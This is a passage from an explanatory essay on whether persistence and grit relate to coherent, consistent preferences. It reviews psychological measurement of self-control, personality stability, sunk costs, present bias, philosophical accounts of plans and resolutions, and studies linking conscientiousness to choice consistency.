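| Rating by someone else | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Delay task | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Mental control task | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

People's ratings of themselves agree fairly well with ratings by parents, teachers and others who know them, so the questionnaires measure more than self-flattery. But self-ratings hardly agree with the tasks. They account for only 1% of the differences in scores on mental control tasks (the square of the correlation between the two). The mental control tasks don't agree much even with each other.

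Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such figures. The overall average correlation was 0.27, and Duckworth and Kern concluded that self-control is a "coherent but multidimensional construct". ("Coherent" has yet another meaning here, that different measures of a trait correlate.) Dreves and colleagues object that the average includes the high correlations between questionnaires.

In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) concluded that the ability to regulate one's behaviour in the service of longer-term goals "lacks coherence as a construct". They recruited 522 adults online, each of whom completed 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, which produced 193 scores. They then tried to predict each score from the others. Task scores and questionnaire scores could not predict each other. The questionnaires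 were more coherent among themselves, with grit, self-control, goal-setting and attention to the future all contributing to a single factor, which the researchers called goal-directedness.

The results for persistence are just as weak. Dreves and colleagues compared the students' scores on a longer version of the self-control questionnaire with how long they lasted at each task. The correlations were 0.05 for the anagrams, −0.13 for an extremely hard maths puzzle, 0.06 for the ice water and −0.02 for the handgrip. None differed reliably from zero. Lira and colleagues found that students' scores on grit and self-control questionnaires correlated at 0.61 with each other, but scores on the Academic Diligence Task correlated at only 0.06 with the grit questionnaire and 0.12 with the self-control questionnaire.

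In a few cases, students who persisted at one task also tended to persist at another. Persistence at the anagrams correlated with persistence at the maths puzzle (0.38) and the handgrip (0.25). Dreves and colleagues attribute at least part of the correlation between the two puzzles to the puzzles' similar methods of measuring persistence. Across all 13 tasks and tests, the average absolute correlation was 0.09.

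### Why do questionnaires and tasks disagree?

Tests of persistence and self-control partly measure noise. In the study by Eisenberg and colleagues, 150 people took every test twice. The average gap was 115 days, according to *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017). On a scale where 1 means a score is perfectly repeatable, the questionnaires averaged 0.80 and the tasks 0.45.

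These figures are for the average of a person's two sessions. Scores from a single session are less reliable, at roughly 0.67 for a questionnaire and 0.29 for a task. Even if both measured exactly the same trait, their scores would correlate at only about √(0.67 × 0.29) ≈ 0.44. A correlation of 0.10 between such scores would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.10 / 0.44 ≈ 0.23. Noise therefore lowers the measured correlation between questionnaires and tasks, but the true correlation still seems to be weak.

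Eisenberg and colleagues also reduced the noise by combining many task scores into five broader ones, which were about as repeatable as the questionnaire scores. The combined scores still explained only about 1% of the differences in outcomes such as income, drinking and mental health, compared with 10% for the questionnaires.

The tasks are unreliable largely because people differ so little on them, according to *Large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (2019), the full report on the retest. In the Stroop task, for example, people see a colour word printed in a different colour and name the colour of the ink. The mismatch slows almost everyone down, which makes the task useful for studying attention. But for 95% of the students tested by Dreves and colleagues, the delay was between 7 and 231 milliseconds, a range of about a fifth of a second, which can't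 reveal much about who will finish a degree.

The tasks may also measure something other than self-control, which involves putting a distant goal before an immediate temptation. Dreves and colleagues note that people have little to gain from keeping a hand in ice water. Someone with excellent impulse control might see no reason to use it there.

Questionnaires may have the opposite problem of being too close to the behaviour they are meant to explain. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that some people might think, "I drink heavily, therefore I am impulsive". Their answers would then indirectly report their drinking. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study*, which concerns a large study of American children, treats questionnaires and tasks as complementary. Questionnaires are more reliable, while tasks depend less on people's insight into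 themselves or their wish to look good.

Questionnaires are probably better than laboratory tasks for measuring persistence over years, because no laboratory task can include a lawsuit or a near-bankruptcy. But grit scores partly reflect how people see themselves, so findings based on them may not apply to how long people would work at a given task.

### Is grit different from conscientiousness?

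A jangle fallacy is the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names. (A jingle fallacy is the reverse, treating two things as one because they share a name, as may happen with "coherence".) Ponnock, Muenks and colleagues (2020) argue in *Grit and Conscientiousness* that grit is a case of jangle. They gave a diverse group of adolescents a grit questionnaire and a conscientiousness questionnaire. Most earlier studies had compared only total scores, but this one examined how answers to the individual items grouped together. The two sets of items overlapped so strongly that the researchers concluded that grit and conscientiousness "are not unique constructs". A 2016 meta-analysis, quoted by The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, had already described grit as then measured as "simply a repackaging of Conscientiousness".

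*Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* summarizes the opposing case, that grit is distinct from conscientiousness. Duckworth and her colleagues argue that grit concerns effort and interests over several years, whereas someone can be conscientious about a single day's chores. They also found that grit helped to predict success among people with equal conscientiousness scores.

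That difference in meaning is real, but the questionnaire measures it poorly. "I am diligent" could appear in either test, and only one of the eight grit items mentions a length of time in months. Schmidt and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that both parts of grit belong within conscientiousness. If so, the much larger body of research on conscientiousness is also evidence about persistence. That evidence is indirect, however, because people may score high on conscientiousness by being tidy or punctual.

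### Consistency over years, situations and days

Personality researchers also call people "consistent", and they mean at least three different things by it:

- Keeping one's rank: the most diligent student in a class is still among the most diligent at the reunion twenty years later, even if everyone has become more diligent.
- Acting alike across situations: someone who is careful with money is also careful on the road.
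- Varying little from day to day: a colleague works about as hard on Friday as on Tuesday.

A person can be consistent in one of these ways but not in another. Ruth has probably ranked high for diligence at work for twenty years, but she is not diligent about her diet.

There is strong evidence that people tend to keep their rank on a personality trait relative to others. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio's *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (2000) combined 152 long-term studies to estimate the correlation between people's scores on a trait and their scores about seven years later. It was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. People who are unusually conscientious at 50 therefore tend to remain so, although many of them change rank.

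Whether a person behaves consistently across situations is more doubtful. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel argued that psychologists had greatly overestimated this consistency. Personality questionnaires usually correlated at only 0.2 to 0.3 with behaviour measured in other ways. He concluded that broad traits poorly predict what someone will do in a particular situation. Many psychologists took this as an attack on the idea of personality itself. The low correlations between self-control questionnaires and tasks fit his argument well.

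William Fleeson gave an influential reply in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). Several times a day for two to three weeks, his participants reported how they were behaving at that moment. The typical person regularly showed almost every level of every trait. For example, she might be very diligent at ten o'clock and not at all diligent at four. But her average over many moments was extremely stable. Fleeson proposed that a trait is the whole distribution of a person's behaviour, with its own average and spread, rather than a fixed way of acting.

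For example, suppose Ruth's diligence ranges from 2 to 7 over a week and averages 5, while a friend's ranges from 1 to 6 and averages 3. The friend may be more diligent at a given moment, but Ruth will almost certainly be more diligent on average over a month. Mischel and his critics can therefore both be right, since single actions are hard to predict even when averages are not. The example also suggests that a single 20-minute task would be a poor measure of a trait, even if perfectly designed.

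Hägele and colleagues measured how much an AI model's errors vary between attempts at the same task. Fleeson's participants resemble those models, but their situations changed from one hour to the next, so variation in their behaviour was often appropriate. Being equally diligent at her desk and at a birthday party would not make someone more coherent.

None of these three kinds of consistency requires transitive preferences. Someone could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every day for forty years, and a psychologist would find her very stable.

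### Do people keep the same goals?

Traits describe how people behave, not what they want, so a stable personality does not guarantee stable goals. In *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (2021), Olivia Atherton and colleagues tracked the traits and goals of 251 people from about age 18 to about 40. Participants rated the importance of goals in areas such as money, family, religion, politics and the arts. Goals and traits were both moderately to highly stable. For example, students who cared more than their peers about becoming rich tended to still care more in middle age.

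This is some of the most direct evidence on goal stability, but it concerns how people rank relative to one another in the importance they give to broad areas of life. If everyone's concern for money had fallen sharply by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect. Someone who gave up medicine for property development between the two ages could also rate wealth as very important at both. The ratings don't show how hard anyone worked for these goals.

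## Can an agent be persistent without being coherent, or coherent without being persistent?

Both are possible, because the axioms concern how an agent ranks its options, not how long it works towards a goal.

Marta, a hypothetical collector, has bought and restored antique clocks for forty years. She has driven through snow to auctions and rebuilt her collection after a burglary. But she prefers a French clock to an English one for its case, the English clock to a German one for its age, and the German clock to the French one for its movement. A dealer could use this cycle as a money pump, charging her 50 euros a swap and earning 150 euros each time she returned to the clock she started with. If that happened once a year and she spent 5,000 euros a year on clocks, she would lose 3% of her budget and own slightly fewer clocks, but she would be just as persistent.

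The clock collector's persistence does require some stable preferences, because she has to keep preferring her collection to the alternatives. Suppose she preferred clocks to sailing, sailing to gardening, and gardening to clocks. She might then sell the clocks to plant a garden, and later sell the garden to buy a boat. Circular preferences endanger a goal if the goal is part of the circle, but they may do little harm if they concern only the details of how she pursues it.

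An agent that values novelty might get a utility of 10 from its first week on any project and 3 from each later week. It learns some Portuguese, drops that for pottery, and then drops pottery for beekeeping. If it starts a new project every week, its total utility after ten weeks is 100, compared with 37 if it had stuck to Portuguese. It never finishes anything, but its preferences are complete and transitive, and it maximizes expected utility. It also keeps to its plans, since on the day it starts pottery it already intends to stop a week later.

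If this agent takes up only projects within easy reach, and would rather do nothing than search for others, it doesn't persist at anything, however we describe its goal, but it still violates no axiom. If it went to great lengths to find new projects, it would be fair to say that it persists at seeking novelty.

These cases show only that it is logically possible to have persistence or coherence without the other. The two could still go together in people, for example if a good memory helps with both.

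### When should an agent quit?

Coherence can require an agent to give up. Suppose Ruth, the founder, has spent 60,000 euros on developing a product. Finishing it would cost another 20,000, and success would bring in 100,000. With a 50% chance of success, finishing has an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, in thousands of euros. Then a competitor releases something similar, and her chance of success falls to 5%. The expected gain is now 0.05 × 100 − 20 = −15. If Ruth wants to maximize her expected earnings, she has to stop. The same is true for any chance below 20%, the point at which the expected gain is zero.

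The 60,000 euros she has already spent appear in neither calculation, because she can't get them back. Including them lowers both options equally:

| Chance of success | Expected total if she finishes | Total if she quits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −30 | −60 |
| 5% | −75 | −60 |

Someone who commits the sunk-cost fallacy would finish the product at a 5% chance of success so as not to waste the 60,000. Ruth could also make the opposite mistake. At a 50% chance, she might quit because the product will cost 80,000 in total for an expected return of 50,000, even though finishing would halve her expected loss from 60,000 to 30,000. Past effort matters only through its effect on what remains, for instance by leaving less work to do.

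Sunk-cost reasoning need not violate any axiom, since a person may simply dislike waste. Let *W* be the amount, in thousands of euros, that Ruth would pay to avoid feeling that she wasted her money. She is certain to feel this if she quits and still has a 95% chance of feeling it if she finishes, so her dislike of waste favours finishing by only 0.05 × *W*. This outweighs the expected loss of 15 only if *W* is more than 300, or three times the value of the prize. If she instead dislikes being a quitter, any dislike worth more than 15 is enough. An observer who saw her finish the product wouldn't know whether she had reasoned badly or had unusual values. The same problem arises in interpreting experiments where gritty people keep going at a loss.

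### Can it be reasonable to persist against the evidence?

In their 2019 article *Grit*, the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul point out that an agent that considers only expected value must abandon a goal as soon as another option looks better. If the goal's chance of success falls, this can happen even when the agent values that goal more than any alternative. Most doctorates, novels and marriages go through periods when the prospects look poor, and someone who always quit at such times would need a lot of luck to complete anything difficult.

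Their solution concerns what they call an evidential threshold, which is how much evidence a person should require before she changes her mind about her chances. They argue that the evidence about a long project is usually inconclusive, so more than one threshold is reasonable. A person does better with a reasonable threshold that helps her achieve her goals, so hers should rise once she has committed herself. For example, a student who hasn't chosen a subject can rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once she has chosen physics, a single bad exam should not convince her that she lacks the ability. She should still study differently in response and keep track of such results, and if enough of them accumulate, she should lower her expectations sharply.

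There can be a lot of room for disagreement about when to stop. A novelist thinks there is an even chance that her manuscript is good. It would cost her 20 to keep looking for a publisher, and she would gain 100 if the manuscript is good and nothing if it is bad, so continuing is worthwhile only if the probability that it is good is at least 20%. Publishers reject every bad manuscript and also a share *r* of the good ones. After *n* rejections, the probability that hers is good is *r*ⁿ / (1 + *r*ⁿ). This falls below 20% at the seventh rejection if *r* is 0.8, and at the fourteenth if *r* is 0.9. Since she doesn't know *r*, she could reasonably stop at either point.

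Morton and Paul don't think commitment excuses delusion. In their example, an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes, despite many attempts, resolves to become a world-class runner. Her resolution doesn't change the significance of the evidence she already has, so she should still conclude that she will fail. They also reject the idea that people should believe their chances are poor but act as if they were good. They compare this to treating a ladder as sound while believing it isn't.

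They also don't recommend grit to everyone. A student with little money who stays in a course he is failing could lose his funding and have to leave college. He may do better if he remains highly sensitive to bad news, even after committing himself.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this account doesn't explain how a person's reasoning before she commits to a goal fits with her reasoning afterwards. Conditionalization, the usual rule for revising probabilities, requires that the probability someone assigns after learning a fact equal the one she previously assigned on the supposition that the fact was true. Suppose the novelist thought before she began that seven rejections would leave her with a 17% chance. If she then receives seven rejections and puts her chance at 25% only because she is now committed, she breaks the rule. Morton and Paul prefer to state their view in terms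 of plain beliefs and don't work out a version for probabilities. If their view does apply to probabilities, this kind of grit makes a person's beliefs somewhat less coherent over time.

### Impatience and broken plans

Persistence and coherence are most alike in dynamic consistency, which means keeping to one's earlier plans. A common reason for failing at this is present bias, or giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In a simple model, a person multiplies the value of everything later than today by a number called beta. Suppose beta is 0.5, she doesn't otherwise discount the future, and she can have either 100 euros on a certain day or 150 euros a week later.

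A steady discounter instead multiplies value by the same factor, here 0.6, for every week of delay. The table compares the two people.

| | Value of the 100 | Value of the 150 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, four weeks before | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| Present-biased, on the day | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Steady, four weeks before | 13.0 | 11.7 | 100 |
| Steady, on the day | 100 | 90 | 100 |

The present-biased person plans to wait and then doesn't, while the steady discounter never plans to wait, so she is impatient but dynamically consistent. An experimenter who offered them the choice only on the day would see both do the same thing and could not tell which had changed her mind.

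The present-biased person satisfies the axioms on each date, but her rankings on different dates conflict, and this can keep her from persisting. Suppose a task takes effort worth 100 on the day she does it and brings her a benefit worth 150 a week later. She halves the value of anything in the future, so doing the task today is worth −100 + 75 = −25 to her, while doing it next week is worth −50 + 75 = 25. She therefore decides every week to start the following week, and she never starts.

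### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks people overcome such conflicts by bargaining with their later selves. Suppose the present-biased person expects to face the choice between 100 now and 150 in a week three times, a month apart. On the first occasion, she values her possible policies as follows:

| Policy | Value today |
|---|---|
| Take the 100 every time | 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 |
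| Wait every time | 75 + 75 + 75 = 225 |
| Take the 100 today, then wait | 100 + 75 + 75 = 250 |

If she had to make one choice for all three occasions, she would rather wait every time than never wait. But making an exception today looks even better to her, and making another will look better next month.

In Ainslie's account, she can escape by treating today's choice as a test case. If she takes the money now, she will expect to take it next month too. The policy worth 250 is then no longer realistic, and she waits because 225 is more than 200. She keeps to the rule because breaking it would undermine her confidence in her future behaviour. Ainslie uses a smoother discounting formula, like the one psychologists use in delay-of-gratification tasks, but grouping the choices helps there too. Grouping doesn't help a steady discounter, who prefers the 100 on each occasion and therefore in the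 whole series.

The account fits the way many dieters and recovering alcoholics relapse. After giving in once, they suddenly lose confidence and stop trying. The direct evidence is weaker. In experiments, having people choose for a whole series of occasions at once has made them only modestly more patient.

These rules have drawbacks. They invite excuses, such as smoking "only on my birthday". They can also make people rigid. A student who loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class may decide that she can't speak there, so that another failure won't damage her confidence elsewhere. And someone who was sure she would wait next month, whatever she did today, would have no reason to wait today.

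If Ainslie is right, some persistent people have conflicting preferences, like everyone else, but have become good at managing them. Their years of steady work would then be poor evidence that their underlying preferences are consistent.

### Plans and resolutions

Edward McClennen proposed a simpler solution in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Suppose the present-biased person can sign a contract four weeks ahead that forces her to wait but reduces the 150 euros to 140. A naive planner expects to wait anyway, doesn't sign, and ends up with 100. A sophisticated planner foresees this, signs, and gets 140. A resolute planner decides to wait, does so without a contract, and gets 150.

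McClennen argued that being resolute can be rational, because a person's earlier and later selves both prefer its result to that of the contract. Even on the day, she values 150 in a week at 75 and 140 at only 70. But on the day she can also take the 100, which she then values more than either. It isn't clear why she should care at that point that her plan was better than a contract she never signed.

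On Michael Bratman's account, people form intentions because they can't decide everything afresh each morning, so they make partial plans and fill them in later. Someone who has decided to spend June in Portugal needs to book a flight and has a reason to turn down work that month. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* considers three norms for such plans. A person's plans should be consistent with each other, she should intend the necessary means to her ends, and her plans should be fairly stable over time.

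Bratman thinks stability has limits. Morton and Paul quote his advice to reconsider a plan when the world differs in a relevant way from what one expected when making it. The drop in Ruth's chance of success from 50% to 5% is such a difference, but the smell of dessert on Friday is not, because she already knew on Sunday what dessert smells like.

Bratman also needed to explain when people should keep an intention they no longer want to carry out. In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts describes him as rejecting two earlier theories. He rejects resolution because it makes people too rigid when they come to evaluate their options differently, and sophistication because it can't explain why they should ever keep an intention against their current preference. Bratman's alternative depends on regret. If on Saturday Ruth would regret eating the dessert and would be glad to have refused it, she should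 refuse it on Friday.

A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka shows how this differs from being resolute. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if tonight you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon, drinking it won't change whether you have the money. A resolute person would drink it anyway, since that was the plan. Bratman thinks you shouldn't, because you wouldn't be glad afterwards that you had. But if you know tonight that you won't drink it, you probably can't form the intention, so you won't get the money.

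Richard Holton focuses on temptation. According to Ferrero's (2012) review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton holds that people resist temptation through willpower and resolutions, which are a special kind of intention. He also distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, which is acting against one's judgement of what is best. *What in the world is weakness of will?* illustrates the difference with a smoker who admits that she would be better off quitting but has never resolved to quit. She is akratic when she smokes, but Holton would call her weak-willed only if she had made a resolution and broken it.

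Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. By Friday evening Ruth may think that one dessert will do her no harm. Holton therefore treats a resolution as two intentions. Ruth intends to skip the dessert, and she also intends not to let Friday's appetite change her mind about it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe a related puzzle. Once a person's desires and judgement have shifted, giving in appears rational given what she now believes and wants, but irrational given her resolution.

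All these views need a way to distinguish temptation, which people should resist, from new information, which they should use. The person making the decision can find it hard to tell them apart. An exhausted founder may have good evidence that her company will fail but dismiss her doubts as a moment of weakness, or she may treat one bad week as good evidence that it will fail.

### Does rationality apply only at a moment?

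In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that rationality has no basic requirement to be consistent over time. In his view, what a person ought to believe at a given moment does not depend directly on what she believes at other times. When deciding what to believe, she should treat her past and future opinions as she would treat other people's.

One objection is that someone who keeps changing his mind is obviously irrational. Hedden replies that such a person can be irrational because some of his beliefs don't fit his evidence when he holds them, not because they fail to match his earlier ones. He imagines a physicist called Frank who switches to a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything new. Frank's evidence supports the same beliefs at lunch as at breakfast. A dozen physicists at a conference, by contrast, can all rationally defend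 different interpretations because they may have different evidence.

Hedden supports this with a thought experiment about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the woman, but we can work out what each copy should believe from that copy's present evidence alone. Hedden concludes that rules such as conditionalization, which connect a person's beliefs to her earlier ones, are mistaken. If he is right, we can't fault the gritty novelist for breaking conditionalization, though her beliefs must still fit her evidence.

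He has extended the view to action. One of his examples builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman with left-wing views who knows he will be right-wing by middle age. The nobleman will inherit 100,000 dollars at 60. While young, he can sign a contract that will give half to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other half to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep the money than make both. Yet at each age he prefers to make the gift he can make then, whatever he does at the other age.

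If the nobleman can't control his later self, he can make both gifts without either decision being a mistake, because he can only decide what to do at the moment he is in. Hedden compares him to two people in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for himself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We don't conclude that either of them was irrational. But if the nobleman could have bound himself to give only to the left and didn't, his decision as a young man was irrational when he made it.

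The nobleman is also a hard case for Bratman's appeal to regret. At 60 he will regret having given to left-wing causes, but it isn't obvious that a committed young socialist should be guided by that regret.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to question whether rationality requires dynamic consistency at all. Others think the view leaves something out. *Reasons without Persons*, a review of Hedden's book, gives the example of finishing a bachelor's degree, which takes a stable commitment to a field of study. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm that applies over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Suppose someone intends to visit Japan before she turns 50 but never chooses a date. By her fiftieth birthday something has gone wrong, but it is hard to name the day on which it did, because on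 any given day she could reasonably leave the choice until the next.

Hedden's view concerns only what counts as irrational. The nobleman may make no mistake, but he would be richer if his younger and older selves could keep an agreement. Dynamic consistency can therefore help people finish long projects, whether or not rationality requires it.

### Conflict among a person's goals

Unlike the nobleman, whose goals conflict across decades, many people have goals that conflict at the same time. A father may want to attend every school play and also to run a fast-growing company. This conflict could lead to incoherent preferences, but it doesn't make them incoherent by itself. He could consistently give up an evening's work for a play but never a major contract. He would be incoherent if he valued the same play differently from one comparison to the next, so that his choices formed a circle.

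The psychologists Robert Emmons and Laura King measured such conflict in *Conflict Among Personal Strivings* (1988). Students listed things they typically tried to do and judged, for each pair, whether success at one would help or harm the other. Those with more conflict reported more negative emotions, depression and physical complaints. The researchers also sampled students' thoughts and activities over three weeks. Students thought more about the goals that conflicted with others, but acted on them less.

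This suggests that conflict may reduce persistence, although people may instead see more conflict around goals they are already neglecting. In *Goal Conflict and Psychological Well-Being* (2017), Joseph Gray, Daniel Ozer and Robert Rosenthal combined many later studies and confirmed that people with more goal conflict tend to be more distressed, but those results concern well-being rather than effort.

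In *Interference and Facilitation Among Personal Goals* (2004), Michaela Riediger and Alexandra Freund found that a person's goals can interfere with each other but can also help each other, as when cycling to work saves money and improves fitness. People whose goals helped each other tended to pursue them more actively. Interference was linked to lower well-being, but not to how actively people pursued their goals.

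## Do persistent people make more consistent choices?

There is little evidence that persistent people make more consistent choices. Several research teams have measured both how consistently people choose and a trait related to persistence, usually conscientiousness or self-control. One statistical model of Canadian students' choices showed a fairly strong link, but more direct comparisons have mostly shown links close to zero. In two sets of experiments, grittier people were more likely to keep going at a loss.

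### Separating tastes from mistakes

Someone may pick a safe lottery in one question and a risky one in the next because the odds differ, because she is unsure how much risk she likes, or because she ticked the wrong box. Jagelka (2020), in *Are Economists' Preferences Psychologists' Personality Traits?*, tried to distinguish these causes in 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school. Each student made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and 48 choices between an earlier and a later payment. One choice, drawn at random, counted for real money, which gave students a reason to answer carefully.

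Many of the lottery questions came in lists of ten. The higher prizes became more likely further down the list, which favoured the riskier lottery. A student should therefore switch from the safer lottery to the riskier one at some point and not switch back. In the last row, both lotteries paid their higher prize for certain and the "riskier" one paid more, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it.

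In Jagelka's model, each student's risk aversion shifts a little at random around her own average before every question. The typical size of these shifts measures how unstable her tastes are. She also has a fixed chance of mistakenly picking the option she likes less. Patience works the same way.

Suppose a student's risk aversion averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and she makes a mistake 10% of the time. Each question has a tipping point, the level of risk aversion at which the two lotteries are equally attractive. She prefers the riskier lottery whenever her risk aversion is below it.

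| Tipping point of the question | How often she prefers the riskier lottery | How often she chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 77% |
| 3.0 | almost 100% | 90% |

At a tipping point of 1.5, she chooses the riskier lottery about 77% of the time (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1). At 3.0, her tastes almost never shift far enough to change which lottery she prefers, so nearly all of her unexpected choices are mistakes. Because of this difference, researchers can use the model to estimate instability and mistakes separately.

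In a later version of the paper, Jagelka (2023) showed that explaining the students' choices requires both unstable tastes and mistakes. Students switched at inconsistent points across comparable lists 1,031 times and switched back within a list 2,779 times. A simulation with unstable tastes but no mistakes produced a similar number of inconsistent switching points (1,025) but only 198 cases of switching back. Tripling the instability raised the cases of switching back to 2,628, but it also raised the inconsistent switching points to 1,657, far more than in the data.

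### Did conscientious students have more stable preferences?

Jagelka then estimated how much of the variation between students each trait could explain. The figures for conscientiousness changed between versions of the paper:

| Variation explained by conscientiousness | 2020 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rates (impatience) | a third | a third |
| Risk aversion | 9% | 7% |
| Stability of these preferences | 23% | a third |

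Mistakes, however, were associated with low cognitive skill. The published article, Jagelka (2024), reports that cognitive ability and three personality traits together explain up to 60% of the variation in preferences and in the capacity to choose consistently, compared with up to 50% in the 2020 version.

A third of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, which is far higher than most correlations between personality questionnaires and laboratory tasks. But when Jagelka added up each student's patient or safe choices and compared the totals with simple personality scores, he found the same weak links as earlier researchers. The stronger links appear only after the model removes its estimate of the noise from both the choices and the personality measures. Removing noise is reasonable because noise hides real links, but the result then depends on whether the model describes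 the noise correctly.

In summarizing his results, Jagelka says that conscientious students were more patient, but for the stability of their tastes he gives only the share of variation explained. That share could be large whether conscientious students had steadier or less steady tastes.

Jagelka built his measure of the students' conscientiousness from survey questions about ambition, diligence and the ability to delay gratification, rather than from a standard personality test. To check the measure, he later gave both these questions and a standard Big Five questionnaire to 651 people aged 18 to 25. The two measures of conscientiousness correlated at 0.69 (0.63 among the Canadians), which is good for a substitute. Questions about ambition and diligence may be closer to persistence than a standard test, which also covers tidiness. However, people who say they can delay gratification are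 likely to choose later payments, so part of the link with patience may be built into the measure. This objection applies less to the link with stability.

Even if conscientious people do have steadier tastes, this wouldn't show that they obey the axioms of expected utility more closely. The model assumes that students always maximize expected utility given their tastes at that moment, except when they make a mistake. Jagelka points out that the apparent instability could also be uncertainty about one's own tastes. Ruth, who couldn't rank the ring against the trip to Japan, might look unstable in such a study.

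### Do the results hold for younger children?

*Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences* (Chavez, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis of 2,204 fifth graders in Mianzhu, in China's Sichuan province. The children made 60 choices between lotteries for tokens that counted towards prizes. Their teachers rated their personalities, so the study didn't rely on ten-year-olds to describe themselves. In the paper's model, a child either guesses or thinks about the choice, and a child who thinks may still misjudge how much she values each option, which the researchers call noise.

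The link between cognitive skill and mistakes held up, as both boys and girls with higher IQ scores guessed less. Conscientious boys had less noise in their choices, but the researchers report no such effect for girls. A simpler analysis counted how often children switched back and forth within a list. In that analysis, conscientiousness was associated with less switching among girls, but among boys, openness to experience was.

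If conscientiousness strongly affected consistency, the effect should appear in both sexes and under both methods. The researchers also tested whether IQ and the five personality traits together affected noise. The *p*-values were 0.07 for boys and 0.15 for girls, so neither result met the usual standard of 0.05.

The same paper gives a reason to be careful with all such models. In its simplest model, girls appeared to be 12% more risk-averse than boys. When the researchers allowed for guessing, lasting differences in noise between children and a more flexible utility function, the same choices made boys appear 29% more risk-averse than girls. Jagelka reports that his results hold under several different utility functions, but he assumes that a student's tastes shift independently from one question to the next. Chavez and colleagues found that some children's choices were noisy throughout.

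### Is consistency in choice a trait?

A personality trait can be linked to consistency in general only if people who are consistent in one setting tend to be consistent in others. Within a single series of choices, people who are consistent on some choices do tend to be consistent on the rest. Chavez and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the variation in noise came from lasting differences between children, and the rest from changes from one choice to the next. The estimate depends on the model, and a version without guessing or personality traits attributed only 16 to 18% to lasting differences.

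People who are more consistent in one experimental task also tend to be somewhat more consistent in others. Chen and colleagues had 302 supermarket customers divide money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. They scored each set of choices with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), where 1 is perfect consistency. The scores correlated at 0.41 between the risk and social tasks, 0.31 between the risk and food tasks, and 0.25 between the social and food tasks.

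Part of this may come from people using similar shortcuts in both tasks rather than from a general ability to choose well. The risky and social tasks used similar screens, and some people tended to pick an option near the middle. Of those who did this in the risky task, 45% also did it in the social task, compared with 20% of the others. Practice also helped, with the average CCEI rising from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second in a separate group of 1,055 customers who did only the risky task.

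These 1,055 customers' scores in the experiment did not correlate with scores based on two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The researchers also tested whether each person's choices fitted a utility function better than a random reshuffling of the same choices would. In the experiment 77% passed, but only 23% did in the supermarket, and those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket. Supermarket scores from different years correlated with each other at only 0.11 to 0.19.

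Shoppers may have good reasons for appearing inconsistent. Chen and colleagues found that their customers' tastes differed between spring and the colder seasons of autumn and winter, with a shift from meat towards vegetables in spring. Someone who enjoys fresh vegetables in April and stew in December can fail the test simply because her tastes change with the seasons. The supermarket scores therefore contain a lot of variation unrelated to the quality of people's decisions, which would weaken any correlation with a trait.

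The study also includes the most direct test of whether conscientious people have more coherent preferences, because the 1,055 customers answered a ten-question personality test. One extra point of conscientiousness was associated with a CCEI 0.002 higher in the experiment and 0.002 lower in the supermarket, but neither figure was reliably different from zero. By comparison, shopping on ten more days a month was associated with a supermarket CCEI about 0.024 higher. The personality test covered five traits, so only about two questions measured conscientiousness, and such a crude measure could have missed a modest link. It was less likely to miss a strong one, at least in the experiment, where the CCEI clearly separates people's choices from random ones.

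Feelings may matter as well as traits. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, studied barcode records of daily purchases by 1,664 Danish households. People who reported stress or anxiety made more efficient choices than others in similar financial circumstances. Crawford and Pless suggest that worry makes people pay more attention to prices, but they can't establish this from their data, because attentive people may also be more aware of reasons to worry. In the Chinese data, people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, made slightly less consistent choices in the experiment and showed no clear difference in the supermarket. If both findings hold, whether worry goes with more or less consistent choices depends on the setting.

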